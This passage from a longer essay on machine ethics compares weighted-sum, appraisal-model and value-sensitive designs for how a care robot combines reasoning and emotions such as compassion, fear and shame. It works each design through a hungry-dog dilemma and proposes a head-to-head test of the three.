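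Raz's second argument bears more directly on compassion. Many people would be insulted by an offer of money to abandon a friend for the evening. On Raz's view, being unwilling to make such exchanges is part of being a friend, so their refusal doesn't mean they have put a high price on the friend's company. If he is right, a companion robot that worked out how many minutes of cleaning were worth one minute at a deathbed would fail as a companion even if it always stayed. Critics can point out that people do take better-paid jobs far from their friends. Raz distinguishes that from selling an evening, but the distinction is harder to draw for a machine whose designer must assign numbers to both.

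Ranking values by importance doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *The Fragmentation of Value*, Nagel (1977) rejects any general system of priorities for practical conflicts, with or without a common denominator, and trusts good judgement in the particular case instead. A designer could try to imitate this judgement by training a machine on many individual verdicts, but an inspector would then have no general rule to read.

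### Reasons that exclude or silence others

A strong reason can outweigh a weaker one, but Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that one reason can also conflict with another by excluding it. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a woman is offered an investment that she must accept or decline that night. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she declines without weighing its merits. Her tiredness gives her a reason to leave the investment's merits out of her decision, although it doesn't make the investment any worse.

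Hospitals tell staff to allocate beds by medical need and ignore personal attachments. Suppose a robot must give the last bed to either a stranger with a need of 0.60 or a patient it has looked after for months, with a need of 0.55. If attachment adds even 0.06, the familiar patient gets the bed. A lower weight on attachment would prevent this, but not if the attachment were strong enough. The rule requires a weight of zero, and only for decisions of this type, because attachment may be a good reason to visit the familiar patient afterwards. A program can represent this with a weight that drops to zero in some situations, but the important moral decision is then the rule that specifies those situations, which no weight can supply.

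In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit build something similar into a program that weighs reasons. An "undercutter" reduces a reason's weight to zero, while an "attenuator" only lowers it. In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is watching. The promise and your own pleasure are reasons to eat it, each with a weight of 2. Your niece's hunger (3) and pleasure (2) favour giving it to her, but she stole a toy earlier, which counts against rewarding her (3). Simple addition gives 4 for eating the cake and 2 for giving it away.

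If you then learned that the toy was your niece's own, this would undercut the last reason, and giving her the cake would win with a score of 5. If she had instead apologised, that might act as an attenuator and halve the reason's weight. The score would then rise only to 3.5, and you would still eat the cake. The program can cancel a reason as well as outweigh it, but the remaining reasons still share one scale. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights from cases whose correct verdicts are known, using a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by selection and variation.

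John McDowell made a stronger claim about virtue in the late 1970s. He argued that seeing a situation clearly "silences" a virtuous person's temptation to act wrongly, so that it provides no reason to act at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A virtuous nurse alone with a sleeping patient's wallet would therefore see no reason to steal the money. Following Aristotle, McDowell distinguishes virtue from self-control, in which a person feels the temptation and resists it. By this standard, Boo, the character who steals the candy once she is hungry enough, is at best self-controlled. A designer who wanted a virtuous robot would have to remove the benefit of theft from the calculation instead of giving honesty a higher priority.

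Silencing explains temptation better than it explains sacrifice. A firefighter who enters a burning house to save a child may have no doubt about what to do, but the danger still seems to matter, since it would be a good reason to use a safer door. Silencing also can't explain a conflict between two moral demands, because each would have to silence the other.

### Regret after the better act

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who remembers two different dates for an appointment can check a diary, and the mistaken belief disappears. Someone who wanted to attend two weddings on the same day may still regret missing one of them. Williams thought moral conflict is more like the second case. A person can act for the best and still regret what they failed to do, because choosing against a real demand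 does not cancel it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of Antigone, who ought to bury her brother and ought to obey the ruler Creon, who has forbidden it. If she rightly buries her brother, a single total shows only that this was the better option, not whether she still owes anything to the side she decided against. Similarly, a care robot that rightly tells the doctor about the refused medicine has still let down a patient who begged it not to. It should explain itself and try to regain the patient's trust.

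Philippa Foot replied that feeling guilty doesn't prove that a person has done wrong, since people can feel guilty about things they know are innocent, such as giving away a dead relative's belongings. Antigone's regret might show only that she is a decent person in a terrible situation. This weakens the argument that she had two binding obligations, but a robot would have reason to make amends on either view.

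Someone who defends a single scale can also accept most of what Williams says, by using the total to make the choice and keeping the separate entries for later. The value-sensitive agent of Battaglino and colleagues already does this, so a character who lies to help a friend may be ashamed of the lie even though it was part of the best plan. But the shame is as strong as it would be after a lie told for profit, and it is the same whether or not there was a decent alternative. The agent has no separate emotion for regret without guilt.

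### Van Fraassen and the scale of values

Battaglino and colleagues organise their agent's values in a "scale of values", and papers on related versions of the agent cite Bas van Fraassen's article "Values and the Heart's Command" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1973) for this idea. However, the article's main argument is against such a scale.

In deontic logic, the logic of statements about what ought to be done, van Fraassen argues against a view called the "axiological thesis". On this view, something ought to be the case if and only if it would be better overall for it to be so than not. Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, sets out the argument in two steps. First, the view that some moral conflicts may be impossible to resolve is at least tenable in ethics, but the axiological thesis rules it out, so the thesis is itself a contestable ethical claim. Second, a logic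 of obligation should not rest on contestable ethical claims, so it should not rest on the axiological thesis.

In van Fraassen's alternative, the score of an outcome is the set of commands it fulfils. One outcome beats another only if it fulfils all the same commands and at least one more. Suppose a robot has three commands: report missed doses, keep patients' secrets, and apologise to anyone it lets down. A patient has told it in confidence about a missed dose.

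| Outcome | Commands fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Report and apologise | Report, apologise |
| Report without apologising | Report |
| Keep the secret and apologise | Secret, apologise |
| Keep the secret without apologising | Secret |

The first outcome beats the second, and the third beats the fourth. Neither the first nor the third beats the other, because each fulfils a command that the other breaks. On van Fraassen's definition, something ought to be the case if it is true in some outcome and no outcome where it is false fulfils all the same commands. The robot therefore ought to apologise whatever it does. It also ought to report the dose and ought to keep the secret, but it does not follow that it ought to do both, which would be impossible.

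These scores are sets, with no numbers to add and no ranking of honesty above loyalty. The article therefore doesn't support an agent that adds up the priorities of its values, let alone one in which, as Battaglino and colleagues put it, pride and shame on one side and joy and distress on the other compensate each other. It doesn't rule out such an agent either, because Van Fraassen objects to making a scale of values the foundation of obligation, and people may well have such scales. Battaglino and colleagues want to simulate how characters choose, so they can assume that a character ranks values without claiming that the ranking settles what the character ought to do. Someone who used the same agent to guide a real robot would need to make that claim.

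Innala rejects the second step of the argument because no philosophical logic is neutral in the way it requires. A logic of time suited to Newton's physics differs from one suited to Einstein's, and even classical logic rules out the view, held by some philosophers, that there are true contradictions. Innala then defends a logic in which obligations depend on the intrinsic value of the possible worlds open to the agent. If this criticism is right, designers may build on a scale of values, but they should present that scale as a moral position that others can reject.

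### Choosing without a sum

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, show how much a decision depends on the rule for combining considerations. In their example, a program decides whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child in the Vietnam War. Censoring it has one point in its favour, that it protects the child's dignity, and one against, that it suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up has two points in its favour, that it preserves the document and keeps a public-domain picture available, and one against, that it fails to protect the child's dignity.

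| Rule | Censor | Leave up |
|---|---|---|
| Count the points in favour | 1 | 2 |
| Use only the most decisive point for each option | Against | Against |
| Permit options with at least two points in favour | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Forbid options with any point against | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The facts and their evaluation are the same in each row, so choosing the rule is a moral decision. Baum and Slavkovik add that a machine doesn't need a single number for each option, or any number at all, as long as it can work out which options are permissible. It can then use other considerations to choose among them. A designer could use emotion at this step. For instance, if a robot must tell the doctor, compassion could still affect whether it does so in front of the patient's family.

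A strict priority ordering compares options on the most important consideration and moves to the next only if there is a tie. Suppose a robot puts safety first and comfort second. One way of lifting a patient has a 1.0% risk of injury and is painful, and another has a 1.1% risk and is painless. The robot chooses the painful lift, because no amount of comfort can make up for a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk. The ordering never sacrifices safety to comfort, but it doesn't account for how large the differences in risk and pain are.

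An obvious remedy is to treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose it ignores differences of up to 1 percentage point and must choose between three lifts with risks of 0%, 0.8% and 1.6%. It prefers the second to the first and the third to the second because each is more comfortable than the one before, but it prefers the first to the third because the difference in risk is too large to ignore. A fixed limit, such as treating every risk below 1% as safe, avoids the circle but makes the robot treat 0.99% and 1.01% as very different.

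Priorities are harder still to apply when instructions depend on circumstances, as Hansen points out in work on conflicting norms. Suppose a robot has three instructions, from most to least important. The doctor says that a patient who has had a sedative must not walk, the physiotherapist says to take the patient for a walk this afternoon, and the family says to give a sedative this afternoon. A robot that starts with the most important instruction that currently applies will plan the walk, since the patient has had no sedative yet. It will then add the sedative, which breaks the doctor's rule, the most important of the three. It should have looked ahead and left out the sedative.

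Vector-valued reward keeps a separate number for each consideration. The robot discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. With reason and emotion as the two numbers, the options for the patient who refuses medicine might look like this:

| Option | Reason | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Keep quiet | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 |
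| Walk away | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The robot can rule out walking away, but it has no basis for choosing among the other three options. The problem grows with the number of considerations. If ten options had random, unrelated scores, about three would remain on average with two considerations, five with three and seven with four. A robot with separate scores for fear, compassion, guilt and duty would therefore rule out few options. It could ask a nurse, which is often the right thing to do, but the patient may not have time to wait.

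The robot could also pick one of the remaining options at random, but it would then need to remember what it had turned down. Otherwise, it could give up 35 minutes with the frightened patient for the promised phone call, then give up the call for 30 minutes with the same patient. Each choice would be defensible, but the robot would end up with something worse than it had at the start.

Systems that use normative reasons take a third approach. The agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. It has two ranked rules: if someone is in the water, rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off. It pursues the delivery only as far as its obligations allow, so a more valuable parcel can never justify leaving someone to drown. A "moral judge", such as a group of people affected by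 the system, teaches it the rules and their ranking by telling it, after a mistake, which reason it overlooked.

An inspector can read the reason behind each obligation, and the robot can apply it wherever the same fact holds. The drawback is again that the rules don't account for how much is at stake. The thesis describes a robot that ranks rescue above not pushing and therefore knocks someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, and suggests that this is arguably sound reasoning. But the rules depend only on whether someone is on the bridge, so with three people in its way, the robot would have the same obligations and ranking, and would knock all three into the water to save one. The judge could teach it a finer rule about numbers, and then others about how likely each person is to drown. The thesis acknowledges that its framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, and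 proposes using expected outcomes to help rank reasons, which would bring back some of the weighing that the rules replaced.

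## The three designs compared on one dilemma

The hungry-dog dilemma that Lykov and colleagues put to eight language models is small enough to work through by hand in all three designs. The robot must either give the last hamburger patty to the neighbour's hungry dog or obey instructions and cook it for its owner's dinner, and it cannot consult the owner. The numbers below are illustrative, so they show how each design reaches a decision but not what the robot ought to do.

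### Raising the weight

Suppose reasoning favours obeying by 0.6 to 0.4, because the owner gave a clear instruction. Compassion for the dog gives feeding an emotional score of 0.8 and obeying 0.2. Fear of the owner gives the opposite scores. The weighted sum then produces these totals:

| Emotion weight | Compassion: feed | Compassion: obey | Fear: feed | Fear: obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
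| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the compassionate robot feed the dog. The same rise makes the frightened robot favour obeying by 0.40 instead of 0.24. If reasoning had favoured feeding by 0.6 to 0.4, the rise would have made the frightened robot switch from feeding the dog to obeying.

A robot may also have both emotions at once. If they are equally strong and the program averages them, each option has an emotional score of 0.5. The robot then obeys at every weight below 1, so an owner who raised the weight to make the robot kinder would see no change.

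### Deriving compassion, fear and guilt

An appraisal model has to derive each emotion from something the robot represents about the situation:

| Emotion | What the robot has to represent |
|---|---|
| Compassion (pity in the OCC model) | The dog's hunger is bad for the dog, and the robot minds |
| Fear | The robot wants the owner's approval and might lose it |
| Guilt (EMA) | The robot has caused something bad for someone else |
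| Shame (OCC model) | The robot has broken one of its own standards |

In EMA, a fact is relevant only if it has some utility for at least one agent or affects something that does. If the designer gives the dog no preferences and the robot no wish for the dog to be fed, the dog's hunger is irrelevant and produces no emotion.

Suppose instead that the robot gives the dog's hunger a utility of −0.7. Since the hunger is certain, the intensity of the resulting emotion is 0.7. If feeding the dog has a 60% chance of displeasing the owner, and the robot gives the owner's displeasure a utility of −0.5, its fear is 0.3. EMA has no rule for compassion, so it labels the robot's response to the hunger as sadness, and also as anger if the robot holds the neighbour responsible. But Marsella and Gratch use these labels mainly for convenience, for example to choose a facial expression. The appraisal variables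 determine what the robot does, so it can still help the dog without a label for compassion.

Guilt is more of a problem, because EMA attributes an outcome mainly to whoever carried out the action that caused it. If the robot feeds the dog, it deprives the owner of dinner, so EMA produces guilt towards the owner. If the robot cooks the patty, it has neither caused nor worsened the dog's hunger, so on a plain reading of the rules EMA produces no guilt towards the dog. The designer could change this by describing cooking as the action that used up the dog's only chance of a meal.

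In the OCC model, a robot with the standard "do as you are told" would be ashamed of feeding the dog against orders, and one with the standard "never let an animal starve" would be ashamed of obeying them. A robot with both standards would be ashamed of either choice.

The OCC model describes emotions but has no rule for choosing an action, so the designer has to add one. EMA has such rules. If we ignore mood, the robot acts on its strongest emotion, which here is its response to the dog's hunger (0.7). It can end the hunger by feeding the dog, so it plans to do that. If it gave the hunger a utility of only −0.2, fear would be its strongest emotion and it would probably keep the patty for the owner.

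Other rules in EMA would make the robot act differently on the same concern. If only someone else could reach the dog, the robot would ask that person for help. If the robot had little control but the neighbour might still come home, it would tend to put off acting. When a threat is beyond its control, the robot takes an action to avoid it, but the designer has to specify in advance which actions avoid which threats, including whether cooking the patty would avoid the owner's displeasure.

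### Leaving a value at stake

For the value-sensitive agent, let compassion have a priority of 8 and obedience 5, and let the owner's dinner be a goal worth 4. The dog's hunger puts compassion at stake before the robot does anything. Both plans are certain to succeed and have a cost of 1, so each plan's score is joy plus pride, minus shame and distress:

- Feeding the dog restores compassion, violates obedience and makes the dinner impossible: 8 − 5 − 4 = −1.
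- Obeying achieves the dinner: 4.

The robot obeys, although it ranks compassion well above obedience. Under the rules that Battaglino and colleagues published in 2013, an agent expects to reproach itself for a plan only if the plan puts a value at stake. Compassion is already at stake, so the robot expects no shame over the dog. The rules for emotions after the event have the same gap. Under those, an agent reproaches itself when its own action adds a violation, and cooking a patty adds none.

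Battaglino and Damiano apply the rules this way themselves. In their story about the school newspaper, a classmate has already put Tom's value of justice at stake. In their model, if Tom plans to let the matter go, the plan has no effects and he feels no new emotion.

The robot would save the dog only if the priority of compassion exceeded 13, but the scale in the 2014 version of the agent ends at 10. The dinner has an advantage because it counts twice, as joy if the robot cooks it and as distress if it doesn't, while compassion counts only once.

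It might seem enough to treat refusing food to a hungry animal as a violation in its own right. The same study does something similar in the story about the roses, where Wallace's refusal to hand over a key puts loyalty at stake. But compassion is then not at stake until the robot refuses, so feeding the dog restores nothing and brings no pride. The robot still obeys, as the second row shows:

| Rule | Feed the dog | Obey | Choice |
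|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | 8 − 5 − 4 = −1 | 4 | Obey |
| Refusing food is a new violation | −5 − 4 = −9 | 4 − 8 = −4 | Obey |
| Published rules, plus shame for leaving compassion at stake | 8 − 5 − 4 = −1 | 4 − 8 = −4 | Feed |
| The same, plus pride for upholding obedience | 8 − 5 − 4 = −1 | 4 + 5 − 8 = 1 | Obey |

The robot feeds the dog if the penalty for omission is larger than 5, which is 62.5% of compassion's priority of 8. A designer who thinks that letting an animal go hungry is less bad than taking its food away could set the penalty below 8.

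The last row adds pride for preserving a value, an extension that Battaglino and Damiano propose. Every consideration now counts twice, and compassion, at 8, loses to obedience and dinner, at a combined 9. Obedience and dinner are arguably partly the same consideration, since the instruction was to make the dinner. Without the separate dinner goal, feeding would win by 3 to −3.

An earlier version of the agent did penalise omissions. In the 2012 example by Battaglino and Damiano, Agamemnon's country is at stake before he decides, yet he would still feel shame over it if he saved his daughter. That version also multiplies the shame by 1 − *l*, where *l* is the probability that the agent can restore the value later. If the robot could try to get dog food tomorrow with a 50% chance of success, its shame tonight would be 4, so obeying would score 0 and beat feeding. With a 25% chance, its shame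 would be 6, obeying would score −2, and the robot would feed the dog. The two plans score equally at 37.5%. Reducing the shame in this way is a sensible treatment of delay, although it doesn't count the dog's extra night of hunger.

### Side effects of an omission penalty

A penalty for every value left at stake would affect decisions that have nothing to do with the dog. Suppose the patty is gone and the robot is choosing between two chores, each worth 4, one of which takes one action and the other two. The formula divides each total by the number of actions, so without the penalty the chores score 4 and 2, and the robot does the quicker one. With a penalty of 8 for the dog, they score −4 and −2, and it does the slower one. The designer could avoid this by applying the penalty only to values that the robot has an available plan to restore.

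The agent's response to shame could do more damage. Battaglino and Damiano (2015), in *Coping with Moral Emotions*, propose that an agent ashamed of violating a value should lower that value's priority and carry on with its plan. They intend this as a model of how people distance themselves from their own standards. Suppose the dinner is important enough one evening that the robot leaves a dog hungry, and its shame lowers compassion from 8 to 6. The next time it meets a hungry dog, the dinner is worth 4 again, but feeding scores −3 and obeying −2, so the robot leaves that dog hungry too.

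Battaglino and Damiano's rule for remorse suits a moral machine better, because the agent forms the goal of restoring both the value and anything else it has lost. But the agent feels remorse only if one of its own goals has also failed. A thief who gets the candy therefore cares less about honesty afterwards, whereas one who loses a friendship over the theft tries to make up for it. Whether the agent makes amends depends on its own loss, regardless of the victim's. Battaglino and Damiano proposed only the rules, and left to future work how to implement them in a practical agent and keep its conduct stable.

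### Three changes to the case

Suppose the owner loves dogs and would gladly give up the patty. Lykov and colleagues mention a robot that fed the dog partly because it predicted this. In a weighted sum, the prediction might move the reasoned scores to 0.7 for feeding and 0.3 for obeying. But if the robot's fear still scores feeding at 0.2 and obeying at 0.8, then at a weight of 0.5 obeying scores 0.55 and feeding 0.45, so the robot obeys out of fear even though the owner wouldn't mind if it fed the dog. In EMA, the prediction would reduce the fear without any change of setting. If the chance of displeasing the owner dropped from 60% to 5%, the fear's intensity would drop from 0.3 to 0.025.

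The value-sensitive agent's response depends on the wording of the violation condition. If any failure to carry out an instruction violates obedience, the owner's consent makes no difference. If only acting against the owner's wishes violates it, feeding scores 8 − 4 = 4 under the published rules and ties with obeying. Battaglino and Damiano describe such a tie as a dilemma for the character. But the 2013 algorithm keeps its current best plan unless it finds a strictly better one, so the robot would do whichever it considered first. The robot also cannot account for being only 80% sure that the owner would consent, because the formula has one probability for the success of the whole plan and none for whether the plan violates a value.

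Now suppose the dog is in no danger but is whining for more food an hour after eating. If reasoning favours obeying by 0.7 to 0.3 but the whining arouses as much compassion as before, a robot with a weight of 0.5 gives away the dinner, by 0.55 to 0.45. In EMA, a robot that knows about the earlier meal might give the dog's appetite a utility of −0.1, too weak to outweigh the robot's fear of the owner. If it doesn't know, it will make the same mistake as the weighted-sum robot, but an inspector can trace the mistake to a false belief.

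If the value-sensitive agent's violation condition is "a dog is hungry", an eager dog counts as much as a starving one. Under the published rules the robot obeys in both cases, and with the full omission penalty it gives up the dinner in both. To distinguish the two cases, the designer would need a narrower condition, such as "a dog has not eaten for a day".

Finally, the robot may be able to reach the dog only by letting itself into the neighbour's home. The value-sensitive agent predicts no shame for going in, because nobody listed privacy among its values. EMA also leaves out privacy unless the designer has given the neighbour a preference against intruders, and a weighted sum with handwritten scores includes privacy only if whoever wrote the scores thought of it. A language model has an advantage here because it may raise privacy unprompted, but the designer can't be sure that it will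 and has no list of values to check.

### Comparing and combining the designs

| | Emotion weight | Appraisal model | Value-sensitive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it represents | Reasoned and emotional assessments of each option | Events, causes and prospects, and what each agent wants | Values, their violation conditions, goals and plans |
| Where numbers enter | Option scores and the weight | Utilities, probabilities and intensities | Priorities, goal importance, probability and cost |
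| When they merge | At the final choice, though several emotions may already share one score | Within each emotion; in EMA the strongest then guides action | When the agent forecasts a plan's emotional reward |
| What it can explain | Whether emotion changed the choice | Which belief or attribution produced the emotion | Which values and goals counted for or against a plan |
| Work for the designer | Little, if something else supplies the scores | Much: facts, actions, effects and preferences | Much: the same, plus values and violation conditions |
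| Typical failure | Strengthens the wrong emotion | Blames the wrong agent, or lacks a suitable rule for acting | Overlooks an omission or an unlisted value |
| Testing | Eight language models, two reported dilemmas | Comparisons with people's reported emotions | 42 people, three stories |

The entries for the emotion weight describe a real weighted sum, except those on tests, which describe a coefficient in a prompt. The tests also measured different things. EMA's predictions agreed with people's reports of how they would respond to imagined situations that developed slowly, which is evidence about human emotion and coping but not about whether a robot would choose well.

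Appraisal models and value-sensitive agents depend on numbers as much as an emotion weight does, so they raise the same questions about how to measure those numbers and put them on a common scale. Their advantage is that a designer can see what each number represents before the program combines it with the others.

The designs are also compatible. When Battaglino and colleagues built their agent in FAtiMA, they added a component that uses goals and values to determine whether an event is desirable and whether an action is blameworthy. A separate component then uses the OCC model to derive the emotion. Their value-sensitive agent is therefore an appraisal model with explicit moral standards.

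A designer could also add an emotion weight to it. Suppose *w* multiplies pride and shame, and 1 − *w* multiplies joy and distress. Under the published rules, feeding the dog then scores 3*w* − 4(1 − *w*) and obeying scores 4(1 − *w*), so the robot feeds the dog when *w* is above 8/11, or about 0.73. This weight has a clearer meaning because it balances moral emotions against emotions about goals. But a high weight compensates for the missing omission penalty only in some cases, and it would also strengthen the robot's shame at disobeying instructions it should disobey.

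### A head-to-head test

Nobody appears to have compared all three designs on the same dilemmas. The closest study, in which Pontier and colleagues predicted people's criminal choices, compared only the parts of a single weighted sum. The participants also rated their own feelings, so the program didn't have to derive an emotion from an event or detect that a value was at stake.

In a fair test, every design would get the same facts and the same preparation time. One team could write the dilemmas and another could build the agents without seeing them, so that some dilemmas would involve values the builders had not listed. The builders would then tune each agent on half of the dilemmas and keep the other half for the test. They would record their hours, because a small gain in accuracy may not justify months of extra work.

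The dilemmas should come in sets that differ in one detail at a time. Saim and Jiang used such a collection, with two reasonable and two unreasonable versions of each claim. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. They counted reversals and also measured whether adding an emotion narrowed the gap between the reasonable and unreasonable versions. The dog dilemma could vary in whether the dog is starving, whether the owner would consent, and whether the robot caused the hunger. Other changes, such as the dog's colour, should make no difference.

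*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) suggests a further check. It examines whether a language model applies an ethical stance coherently when the wording changes but the moral tension stays the same. One of the tensions it covers is between emotional motivation and cold reasoning. A robot would fail this check if it fed a starving dog under one description but refused under a paraphrase, regardless of which answer is right.

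People would have to judge the answers, and the researchers should ask them separately what a person would do and what a robot ought to do. The judges should see the dilemmas in random order and without feedback, to avoid the practice effect in the study of the three stories. Battaglino and Damiano propose two other improvements. Researchers could offer some participants an action tied to an irrelevant "noise" value, to see whether they pick whatever matches a listed value. They could also ask people which value they associate with an action, which would directly test how the designer matched values to actions. Many people would probably associate leaving the dog hungry with a lack of compassion, although the published rules assign it no penalty.

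If the agents use language models, how researchers record emotion could change the result. *Outraged AI* found that asking models to report their feelings made them punish unfairness more, which is a reason to run each dilemma both with and without such a question. Researchers should also repeat each run, since a single answer can't separate the effect of a design from chance.

If a language model supplies the appraisals, its errors could make a good appraisal model look bad. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* tested language models on scenes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate with or betray the other. The models' inferences from appraisals to emotions were only about 35 to 40% above chance, and the models tended to associate unfairness with anger regardless of the context. The researchers could run the appraisal model twice, once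 with appraisals from a language model and once with appraisals from people. If only the second version did well, the problem would be the language model, not the rules.

Each design also needs a version without emotion for comparison. For the emotion weight, this is a weight of 0, and for the appraisal model, it is a planner that uses the same utilities and probabilities but derives no emotions from them. For the value-sensitive agent, renaming "shame" as "penalty" would leave every first choice unchanged, so researchers would need a sequence of decisions in which an earlier emotion can affect a later choice. For example, a robot that had fed one dog against orders might then try to replace the owner's dinner or become more willing to disobey. Comparing it with the version without emotion would show whether the emotion caused this behaviour.
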